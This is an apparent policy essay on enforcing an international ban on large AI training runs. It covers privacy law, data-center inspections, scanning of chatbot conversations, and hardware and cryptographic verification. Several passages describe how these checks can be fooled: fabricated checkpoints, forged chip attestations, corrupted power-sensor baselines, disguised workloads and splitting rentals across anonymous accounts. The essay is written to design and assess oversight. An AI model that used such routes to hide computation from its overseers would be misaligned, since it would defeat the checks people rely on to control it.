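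Taken literally, the doctrine would leave cloud customers with no protection, since everything they do on a rented chip passes through someone else's machine. The Court has since limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because such records reveal far more about a person's life than bank records do, and because living without a phone is so hard that nobody really chooses to share them.

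The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. One of the phones belonged to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that a couple of hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had agreed to let Google collect it. On June 29, 2026, the Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, with five justices joining the main opinion, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Chatrie could still lose, because a search is lawful if it is reasonable, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

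None of these cases involved rented computing power, but they suggest that courts would protect some cloud records more than others. A customer's name, address and payment details look much like the bank records in *Miller*, so the government could probably demand them without a warrant unless a statute forbade it. In *Chatrie*, the Court compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. The same reasoning should give the most protection to the files customers keep on a rented server, such as a hospital's patient data or a researcher's unpublished code.

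Usage metadata, such as how many chips a customer rented and for how long, is harder to classify. It is more like a phone bill than a diary, and renting 760 H100s is much easier to avoid than carrying a phone. But detailed logs can show when a scientist works, where they log in from and when they start a new project. A court might well accept the collection of monthly totals but object to a complete log. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court left other important questions to the lower courts.

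Even a broad reading of *Chatrie* would do little to protect the people these checks mainly target. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property outside the United States, so a graduate student in Jakarta probably could not invoke it. The amendment also would not restrain the Chinese government if customer records reached it through the draft agreement's technical body. European courts have set stricter limits on keeping records about everyone, but those limits would not bind the Chinese government either.

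### Who would lose anonymity

The effect on ordinary people depends mostly on where the checks begin.

| Checks begin at | Who would have to identify themselves |
|---|---|
| About 760 H100s, as in the November 2026 rule | Large AI developers and other big corporate customers, with their owners |
| 16 H100s, as in the draft agreement | University labs, start-ups, hospitals and animation studios as well |
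| Any rented machine, as in the 2024 proposal | Students, hobbyists, journalists and anyone who rents a server for a website |

Few customers at the top of the table have much anonymity to lose. Nobody rents $24 million worth of chips without signing a contract, so the provider already knows the company's name. An identity check would also reveal the company's investors, some of whom may have legitimate reasons for staying anonymous.

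At the low end of the market, the checks would affect many people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. An activist who rents a cheap server abroad to run a website that is banned at home may rely on the provider not knowing who they are. Under a rule like the 2024 proposal, the provider would keep the activist's name, address and login times for years. The activist's own government might then get these records through a legal request, a bribe or a hack.

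A high threshold for identity checks would spare small customers, such as an activist, only if the provider could tell that their accounts did not all belong to one large customer. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold by opening a thousand anonymous accounts and renting one chip through each. The provider could catch clumsy attempts without asking for names by looking for accounts that exchange large amounts of data. To catch a more careful developer, it would have to identify small customers too, or examine what their chips were computing.

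## Inspecting data centers and monitoring what runs in them

The draft agreement would put inspectors and instruments inside data centers to find out what chips are computing, because an enforcer can't learn this just from knowing who rents them. Inspectors would have the most power over training runs that need approval, but they could also enter places where no one had declared any AI hardware.

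### What inspectors could see

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body's staff would get supervised and logged access to all the code and data, at the facility or through an approved secure system. They could refuse the run if they thought they had seen too little. Once training began, they could ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages), including the finished version. They could also order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

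Scher and colleagues list on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic as ways to continuously monitor declared data centers. Operators would also declare their workloads, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check the declarations.

Some of this could be fairly unobtrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors install their own cameras and point them at the chips to detect anyone adding, removing or altering hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers already have security cameras. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes the option of inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring.

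Monitoring only the perimeter of a data center would be less intrusive still. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not go inside the trucks or the plants. A trained model can be sent out of a building over a cable, so Scher and colleagues think that perimeter monitoring would provide clues but not enough assurance.

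If a government suspected hidden activity, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the executive council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it. Because the clause is not limited to staff or to vehicles that could hold a server, foreign officials might search a cleaner going home after a shift. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. The council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil, but a company in Brazil would not have that protection.

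Some innocent sites would attract attention because of their electricity use. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and so do some factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted it into a data center.

The drafters offer lighter checks at military and intelligence data centers partly to make the agreement easier for governments to accept, and they concede that unequal treatment might look unfair.

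Building an inspectorate on this scale would take time. The IAEA agreed its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspections as usable now, but too labor-intensive to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgment that the strictest audits, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible. Governments would therefore have to rely heavily on instruments and records.

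### What each method exposes

The methods differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table runs from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Total power draw and heat | How hard the site is working | Almost nobody |
| Cameras pointed at chips | Whether anyone moves or alters hardware | Technicians who handle the chips |
| Power and network readings inside the site | Whether a job looks like training or inference, and when it ran | The operator and its large customers |
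| Declared workloads | What each job was for and how long it took | Customers and researchers, through their projects |
| Reruns of declared workloads | Whether the declaration was true | Anyone whose data the rerun job used |
| All code, data and checkpoints | Everything that went into a model | Everyone who appears in the training data |

Readings near the top of the table cannot always show what chips are doing. Power draw may show whether chips are developing a model or running one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that energy use is harder to interpret in a building that mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

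Inspectors could protect privacy by checking a data center's power use first and asking for files only if the readings looked wrong. The draft agreement does not require that order. The technical body would choose the methods for declared sites. For any training run that needs approval, inspectors would have full access from the start.

Another option is to require slow connections between chips, which inspectors could verify by checking cables instead of files. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so chips linked by slow cables could run existing models but could not be used for large-scale training. This would suit a company that only sells access to a chatbot, but not an organization with a lawful reason to train models.

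### A hospital's training run

Suppose a hospital group wants an AI that summarizes medical notes. It downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and trains it further on the records of 2.5 million patients. Each record averages 10,000 tokens, which are the word fragments that language models process, so there are 25 billion tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

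6 × (70 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^9) ≈ 1.05 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 5 percent above the threshold for reporting and approval. On 32 H100s, at the speed the drafters assume, the run would take about four days. It would be legal if approved, because the ban on further training of existing models starts at 10^23 FLOP.

To get approval, the hospital would have to open all 2.5 million records to the technical body's staff. They would probably read only a small part of the data, but patients could not know whose records the staff had opened unless the hospital shared the log.

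Scher and colleagues say reviewers might look at training data to make sure nobody is preparing a model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. For the hospital, a random sample of records with names removed should be enough to rule that out. But the hospital could not insist on sharing only that sample, because reviewers could reject the training run if they wanted to see more.

Inspectors could not take data out of the building, but the technical body could demand a copy of the finished model. Language models sometimes memorize passages of their training data and can repeat them, so the copy might contain some patients' details. Under one article of the draft, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another article requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives. Negotiators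 would have to decide which rule prevails for a model that contains traces of medical records.

The technical body could grant medical projects a presumption of approval. That would save the hospital time, but the exemption covers approval and run size, not access to the data.

If the hospital used a model with 8 billion parameters instead, the same records would require only 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold, and the hospital would not have to report anything. Inspectors' access to the records would therefore depend on the model's size, not on how sensitive the records were, and a hospital could protect its patients' privacy by using a weaker model.

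### Why monitoring inference is more intrusive

A large training run keeps many chips busy on one job for days or weeks, constantly exchanging data. Instruments can often detect this activity without anyone reading a file. Inference consists of many short, separate requests, and a power meter cannot distinguish prohibited requests from permitted ones. A chatbot might use the same amount of computation to explain a new training method as to plan a wedding, so a person or a program has to read the conversation to tell the two apart.

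Scher and colleagues expect it to be much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Monitoring inference would also affect far more people than monitoring training. Few organizations train models above 10^22 FLOP, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles.

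AI companies already scan some of these conversations. Scher and colleagues write that many companies monitor inference to detect users trying to make biological weapons, though it is unclear how comprehensive the monitoring is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that automated classifiers would check users' requests and the model's answers in real time for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat to the police.

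A government enforcing a ban could use existing scanning systems by ordering companies to scan for one more subject and report what they found. This would make monitoring easy to introduce, and users might not notice any change.

AI research would be a particularly bad subject to scan for. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, but programmers and students ask about training methods all the time. If a service handled a billion conversations a day and its software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 100,000 innocent conversations to read every day.

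A ban would need this kind of monitoring once a model was dangerous to run or could do much of the work of AI research. Models may well be able to do that research before they are dangerous to run. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited claims by major technology companies that AI was already writing a substantial fraction of their code. Officials might not need to read everyone's chats to find serious research, because it would probably require many copies of a model working for long periods. They could begin with the accounts that used the most computing power.

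### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment applies to routine inspections as well as to criminal searches. In 1963 a San Francisco tenant repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the tenant had a right to refuse. Inspectors need a warrant unless they have consent or there is an emergency. The Court made these warrants fairly easy to get, because inspectors do not have to suspect a violation in a particular building if they have good reason to inspect the whole area. The Court extended the rule to business premises the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), and to workplace safety inspections in 1978.

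The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that turned up stolen vehicles and parts, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

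The Court also held that such a scheme remains valid even if inspectors find evidence of unrelated crimes. An inspector looking for illegal training might therefore be able to report signs of fraud in a customer's files.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled less favorably for inspectors in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and officers could arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. It said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* concluded that the decision appeared to narrow the exception for such industries.

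### Whether data centers would count as closely regulated

No court appears to have decided whether data centers fall under the "closely regulated" industry exception to the warrant requirement, but at present they probably would not. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court found hotels too similar to ordinary businesses to qualify, even though they need licenses and must meet sanitary standards. The Court reasoned that if general rules like these were enough, almost any business would qualify, and it cited a brief making that point from Google, which runs some of the world's largest data centers.

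A ban could change the answer. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that it would be absurd to exclude a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, merely because its regulation was recent. If Congress found that large-scale AI training could kill everyone, required operators to hold licenses and set a schedule of inspections, the owner of a major training cluster could hardly claim to be surprised by an inspection. Monitoring every covered cluster would also help satisfy the third condition in *Burger*, because officials could not single out owners they disliked.

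The argument for warrantless inspection is weaker for other covered clusters. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether anything inherent in running a hotel posed a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare." An animation studio with slightly more than 16 H100-equivalents could argue that nothing in its business poses such a risk. Courts would probably accept warrantless inspections of leading AI developers' hardware, but they might well require some form of review before officials could inspect a studio or a hospital.

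The exception also justifies inspecting the machines better than it justifies inspecting the data on them. It rests on the idea that people who choose to sell guns or run a mine accept inspection of their business, but patients whose records are in a hospital's training data never chose to enter the AI industry. After *Chatrie*, a cloud provider's customers could also argue that files on its servers are still theirs.

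Inspections could still work if they required warrants. In *Patel*, the Court noted that officials can get a warrant without telling the owner, and can guard records while a judge considers an objection. It is harder to see how a warrant for a single search could cover continuous monitoring by camera. For that, the government would probably have to rely on the exception for closely regulated industries or make consent a condition of a license.

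### The chemical-weapons model

Congress has already written warrant rules for international inspectors, in the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans chemical weapons and allows an international team to inspect chemical plants, and Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on it. Under the law, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, officials must first ask the owner for consent, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason."

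The government then needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. It must tell a judge why the inspectors chose the plant, what they will examine and how long they will stay. Most kinds of plant can have only one routine inspection a year. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause that somebody has broken the law.

The draft agreement would allow a challenge inspection based on "credible information," which might fall short of the probable cause needed for a warrant. The information might also come from Chinese intelligence officers who would not want an American judge to see it. If the judge refused the warrant, the United States would have to break either its own law or the agreement.

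The chemical law also bars inspectors from examining financial, personnel or research data, or searching people and their personal cars as they leave, unless the convention itself requires it. The draft agreement would allow exit searches, and the training data it would open to inspectors is often research data. Copying the chemical law's exclusions would therefore protect people well but could keep inspectors from evidence they need.

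The U.S. president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar provision in an AI agreement could exempt the sites that worried China most. A facility agreement can set inspection procedures for an individual plant, according to the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*. A hospital group might use a similar agreement to keep inspectors from seeing patients' names.

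The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets inside buildings through "managed access." During a challenge inspection, the host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has had little testing in a real dispute.

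Parts of managed access would work in a data center. Inspectors could choose racks at random, and the operator could cover equipment unrelated to AI. But logging off the computers would hide the activity the inspectors had come to check. A chemist can detect a nerve agent in a sample without learning how a company makes its legal products, whereas the evidence of a prohibited training run is mostly in the code and data that an operator wants to keep private. To make managed access work for AI, engineers would need a test that could detect a prohibited run without revealing an operator's private code and data.

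## Proving compliance without revealing the computation

Several research groups are trying to build a test that would prove compliance without revealing the computation. They think governments could verify a ban with much less surveillance than the ban's critics expect, because most of the checking would rely on hardware and mathematics.

### The case for technical proof

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an early system of this kind. It was meant to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a prohibited training run. It would leave consumer devices alone and keep developers' models, data and settings confidential.

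Confidentiality could also make a ban easier to negotiate. An agreement's political prospects can depend on verification, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also notes. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its best models, so most of this research aims to protect commercial and military secrets. Patients and cloud customers would benefit incidentally, since a method that hides training data from a foreign spy also hides it from an inspector.

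Some researchers want to build the checks into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes pairing AI chips with a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check each job against agreed rules, which governments could update. One of the designs in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) routes the chip's network traffic through the security processor, so the processor could block prohibited jobs as well as report them.

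Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a much simpler approach. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) favors speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, while remaining cautious about superintelligence. Coinlive reports that his proposals for AI safety are legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial hardware. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

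Under Buterin's plan, each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received new signatures every week from three international bodies. The plan needs almost no surveillance, because the signers don't have to know who owns a chip or what it is computing. The same signatures would work for every chip, so a shutdown couldn't single out one company or a government's critics. It would also stop hospitals' chips, however, which might be tolerable in an emergency but not during a ban lasting decades.

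One critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that the task was daunting, but that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. A longer ban would need methods that let lawful work continue.

### Commitments and spot checks

The simplest method works like a tax audit. The operator submits records that it can't change later, and inspectors check a few at random. The records are hashes, which are short fingerprints of computer files. Anyone with a file can compute its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and changing a single word produces a different one. The check has four steps:

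1. At regular intervals during training, the operator saves a checkpoint and computes hashes of the checkpoint and of the data used since the last one.
2. It sends the hashes to the inspectors and keeps the files.
3. The inspectors choose some segments of the training run at random.
4. A trusted computer repeats those segments from the saved files and compares the results with the hashes.

Shavit's system would also have the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. An inspector could later check the snapshot against a declared training run, which would make it harder to submit honest records for one model while training another.

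A small number of checks goes a long way. Suppose an operator divides a run into 10,000 segments and lies about 5 percent of them. Each random check has a 95 percent chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that 60 checks all miss the lies is:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The inspectors therefore catch at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time while repeating only 0.6 percent of the computation. If only 1 percent of the segments were false, 60 checks would catch the operator about 45 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent would take about 300 checks.

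In the hospital example, 60 checks would send around 15,000 of the 2.5 million patient records through the trusted computer, and nobody would have to read them.

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) handles this by accepting small differences. Engineers can also force the chips to do every operation in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the overhead of doing so at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters.

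A dishonest operator might also fabricate checkpoints that pass the test without doing the training it claims to have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, lists better tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Spot checks require a computer that both sides trust with the operator's files. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, would remove that requirement. For example, an operator could prove that a training run used less than 10^24 FLOP while keeping the model and its training data secret.

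The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. On the same hardware, proving one day of training would take nearly 1,400 years.

Researchers have made progress by narrowing what they prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) proves facts about a finished model instead of its training. The developer commits to the model with a kind of hash before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations in the model, not a complete system.

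A cryptographic proof could show how a model scores on a safety test without exposing the model. It is less useful for enforcing a training limit because it doesn't show how much computation went into the model. A developer hiding a powerful model could also commit to a weaker one and truthfully prove that it was weak.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a method for proving the training itself. The operator first publishes hashes of the training plan, the data and the untrained model. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device on the network cables separately hashes the messages between servers. The auditor then picks random steps, and the operator has to prove only those. Each proof updates a running total of FLOP, which must stay below a limit the operator declared at the start. The auditor learns the FLOP total, the number of layers in the model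 and the model's approximate size.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Nobody has measured the added cost on a real run. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving, at a useful scale, that backpropagation was done correctly. Backpropagation is the calculation that works out how to adjust the model after each step. If proving it turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the whole system.

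The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each word. Both are common in current AI, so the first working version might be unable to check many of the training runs that most concern supporters of a ban.

### Secure enclaves

Some chips already have a secure enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An inspection could work like this:

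1. Both sides read and approve a small test program.
2. The operator sends its encrypted data to the enclave, which decrypts the data inside.
3. The program runs and produces an answer.
4. The chip signs an attestation stating that this program, and no other, produced the answer.

An inspector might learn only "pass" or "fail." A hospital could have a program check that its training data consisted of medical notes, without showing anyone the notes. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The extra cost can be modest. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the developer of a tool that produces verifiable records of how a model was trained and tested puts it at about 10 percent of computing costs.

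Enclaves are not yet practical for large training runs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, although Nvidia planned to change this. A May workshop of more than 100 researchers and engineers similarly concluded that current enclaves were typically impractical for large-scale training and for running the largest models, according to its organizers' account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that AI companies could offer enclave-based checks on inference within two or three years if a regulator required them.

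Enclaves have also been less secure than hoped. Baker and colleagues report that researchers working alone on small budgets have broken leading companies' protections more than once. Under a ban, the likely attacker would be the chip's owner, perhaps helped by a government, who would have physical access to the chip and plenty of time to work on it.

Software updates can fix some flaws, but manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost around $120 billion.

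### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Attestation also depends on digital signatures that nobody can forge. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods based on different mathematics. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and did not mention attestation.

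The public therefore can't tell whether any AI chip is affected. If a chip used a vulnerable signature method, an attacker might be able to forge its attestations. A chip training a prohibited model could then appear to be running an approved chatbot, and location checks that rely on signed replies could fail in the same way.

A website can usually change its signature method with a software update, but this may be harder for a chip if the manufacturer has built the method into the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Designers of verification hardware could use the same standards in new chips, but inspectors would still have to decide how far to trust the old ones.

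### Power readings and slow cables

Inspectors can measure a chip from outside instead of relying on its own reports. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. The software first learned the patterns in the current during permitted activity, including running a model and sitting idle, and then flagged anything different.

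The sensor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It reveals nothing about the content of a job.

This result came from one chip running a small model. If the same false-alarm rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour and would need an automatic way to clear them. An operator could also corrupt the initial recording of permitted work, and the monitor might then miss hidden training with no sign that it had failed. Kimpson suggests regularly testing the monitor with jobs that inspectors know are training.

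Two other 2026 trials, which Kimpson cites, used classifiers built from examples of both training and inference. The classifiers told the two apart with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but in one trial detection fell to 43 percent against a disguise that was not in the examples.

Slow cables would make large-scale training impractical without any need to recognize it. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters across many servers. With ordinary methods, the servers have to combine their adjustments after every step, which amounts to about 140 gigabytes if each adjustment is a 16-bit number. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, this takes:

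140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds

A training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, so the delay at each step would make training impractically slow. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes, so it would cross the same cable almost instantly.

Bandwidth limits wouldn't expose anyone's data, but they would become less effective as training methods improved. Distributed training can cut communication by a factor of 500 at best, which would reduce the average delay to about a fifth of a second per step. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would slow ordinary inference too.

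### Re-running jobs in a sealed room

Spot checks could be private even without zero-knowledge proofs if the trusted computer sat in a room that both sides controlled. Baker and colleagues call this a trusted cluster. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the operator would supervise them and control what information left the room.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, describes a more detailed version:

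1. Devices on a data center's cables hash the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it.
3. Inspectors choose hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching data into a sealed room on its own premises, where each side has a computer that it trusts.
5. Both computers repeat the work and check it against the rules.
6. If they agree, the room releases a short verdict.

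*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device for step 1, to show whether an operator's declared jobs account for all the traffic entering and leaving a data center.

The main attraction is that the United States and China would not have to trust each other's chips. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival governments could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In the MIRI design, the parts that both sides must trust have no computer logic. One of these parts, which an inspector can examine under a microscope, splits a beam of light between two glass fibers.

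Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. It should use parts already on sale and take weeks or months to install. These are goals for a draft design, and nobody has yet shown that the complete system can meet them.

The sealed room would protect people better from foreign inspectors than from their own government. The operator would have to keep customers' data, including their conversations with chatbots, for as long as inspectors might ask to check it. Software in the room could search a random sample of those conversations for prohibited uses. Cankaya wants this software to be easy to change, so that inspectors can re-examine old records when the rules change. The conversations would never leave the building, but officials could add new subjects to the search without installing new equipment.

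### Which methods are ready

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and spot checks | Hashing is routine, but checks on large training runs are still research | Fabricated records |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a full training run | About three years from a deployable proof of concept, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Proving backpropagation at scale |
| Secure enclaves | In use for small jobs; two to three years away for mainstream AI services | Weak physical security |
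| Power sensors | Laboratory trials on individual chips | False alarms and tampering |
| Bandwidth limits | Possible with ordinary network equipment | Better distributed training |
| Sealed room | Draft design | Nobody has tested the whole system |
| Purpose-built security chips | Six to ten years, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Design, manufacture and international agreement |

These estimates could be too cautious. AI tools are making it much cheaper to prove mathematically that software has no security flaws, and speakers at the May workshop hoped to do the same for hardware. Designs also need to survive determined attackers. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install verification systems in a working data center and let an independent team try to defeat them. Lucid sells such technology, but the independent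 team will choose the tests, and the results are to be public even if the systems fail.

Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until engineers can verify training. This is an awkward order for the draft agreement, which mainly restricts training. It would still help, because if proven inference accounts for all of a chip's time, no time is left for a prohibited training run.

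### Chips that nobody declared

With all these methods, an operator can prove only what a particular chip did, but a ban requires proof that no chip anywhere did something prohibited. Better cryptography can't fix this, because inspectors would also need a complete inventory of the chips and an account of how each one was used over time.

Even a small gap in that account can hide a prohibited training run. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 96 percent of them, the missing 288,000 chip-hours would be enough, at the speed the agreement's drafters assume, for a training run just over the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore think that outside sensors best suit the early years of an agreement, before training becomes so efficient that small gaps are dangerous.

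A hidden warehouse of chips is a bigger problem, because its owner would not submit hashes or allow sensors. Chips that refuse to run prohibited jobs could solve this in principle, but millions of existing chips lack this feature, so governments would still need sales records, location checks and searches for undeclared sites. Technical proofs could let a hospital keep its patients' files private, but it would still have to register its chips.

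Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices on the network cables, and sensors that measure power and other physical signals. The other three are national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until research has advanced substantially, but say the other three could be ready soonest. If a ban took effect in 2027, its enforcers would have to rely heavily on information from and about people.

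## Watching researchers and paying informants

Monitoring chips does not show who has worked out a better way to train a model. A new method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and a small experiment on a gaming computer, which no satellite or power meter would detect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice most large secret projects, but are less confident about a few researchers using ordinary hardware to develop a different kind of AI. To find such a group, a government would have to keep track of people with the right skills or hear from somebody who knows what the group is doing.

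### What the draft agreement would ask of researchers

An agency in each country would stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to the restricted topics. It would explain the rules, punish violations and take reports from people who discover a banned method by accident. Scher and colleagues write that penalties "may need to be severe" and cite the prison terms in the 1946 law on nuclear secrets. In a footnote, they raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

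American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers. Supervision by a researcher's home state would protect the researcher from a foreign interrogator but make it harder to speak openly about a secret project run by that state. UN weapons inspectors had this problem in Iraq. In January 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspectors had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad and that none had agreed to speak without an Iraqi official present.

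Emigrants would be in a particularly difficult position. A Chinese-born engineer in California who has criticized the Chinese government might have to answer its officials' questions while relatives still live in China. The clause does not specify whether the engineer could refuse, or whether an emigrant's home state is the country of citizenship or of residence.

On monitoring researchers' employment, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which began funding civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994. That program worked mainly by offering people money. In a 2005 study by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, about a fifth of the 602 Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. A similar offer to AI researchers would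 be much less intrusive than tracking them. Even at $5 million each, paying 500 leading researchers to do something else would cost $2.5 billion a year.

Auditors would work inside selected organizations, and the staff would know who they were. MIRI gives the example of OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors on site to confirm that it has stopped developing new ones.

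MIRI acknowledges that it does not yet have a good working definition of restricted research or a settled way to verify the restrictions. It also expects governments to adopt more invasive methods if the milder ones do not give enough confidence. The draft's list of methods is therefore a poor guide to how far the monitoring might go.

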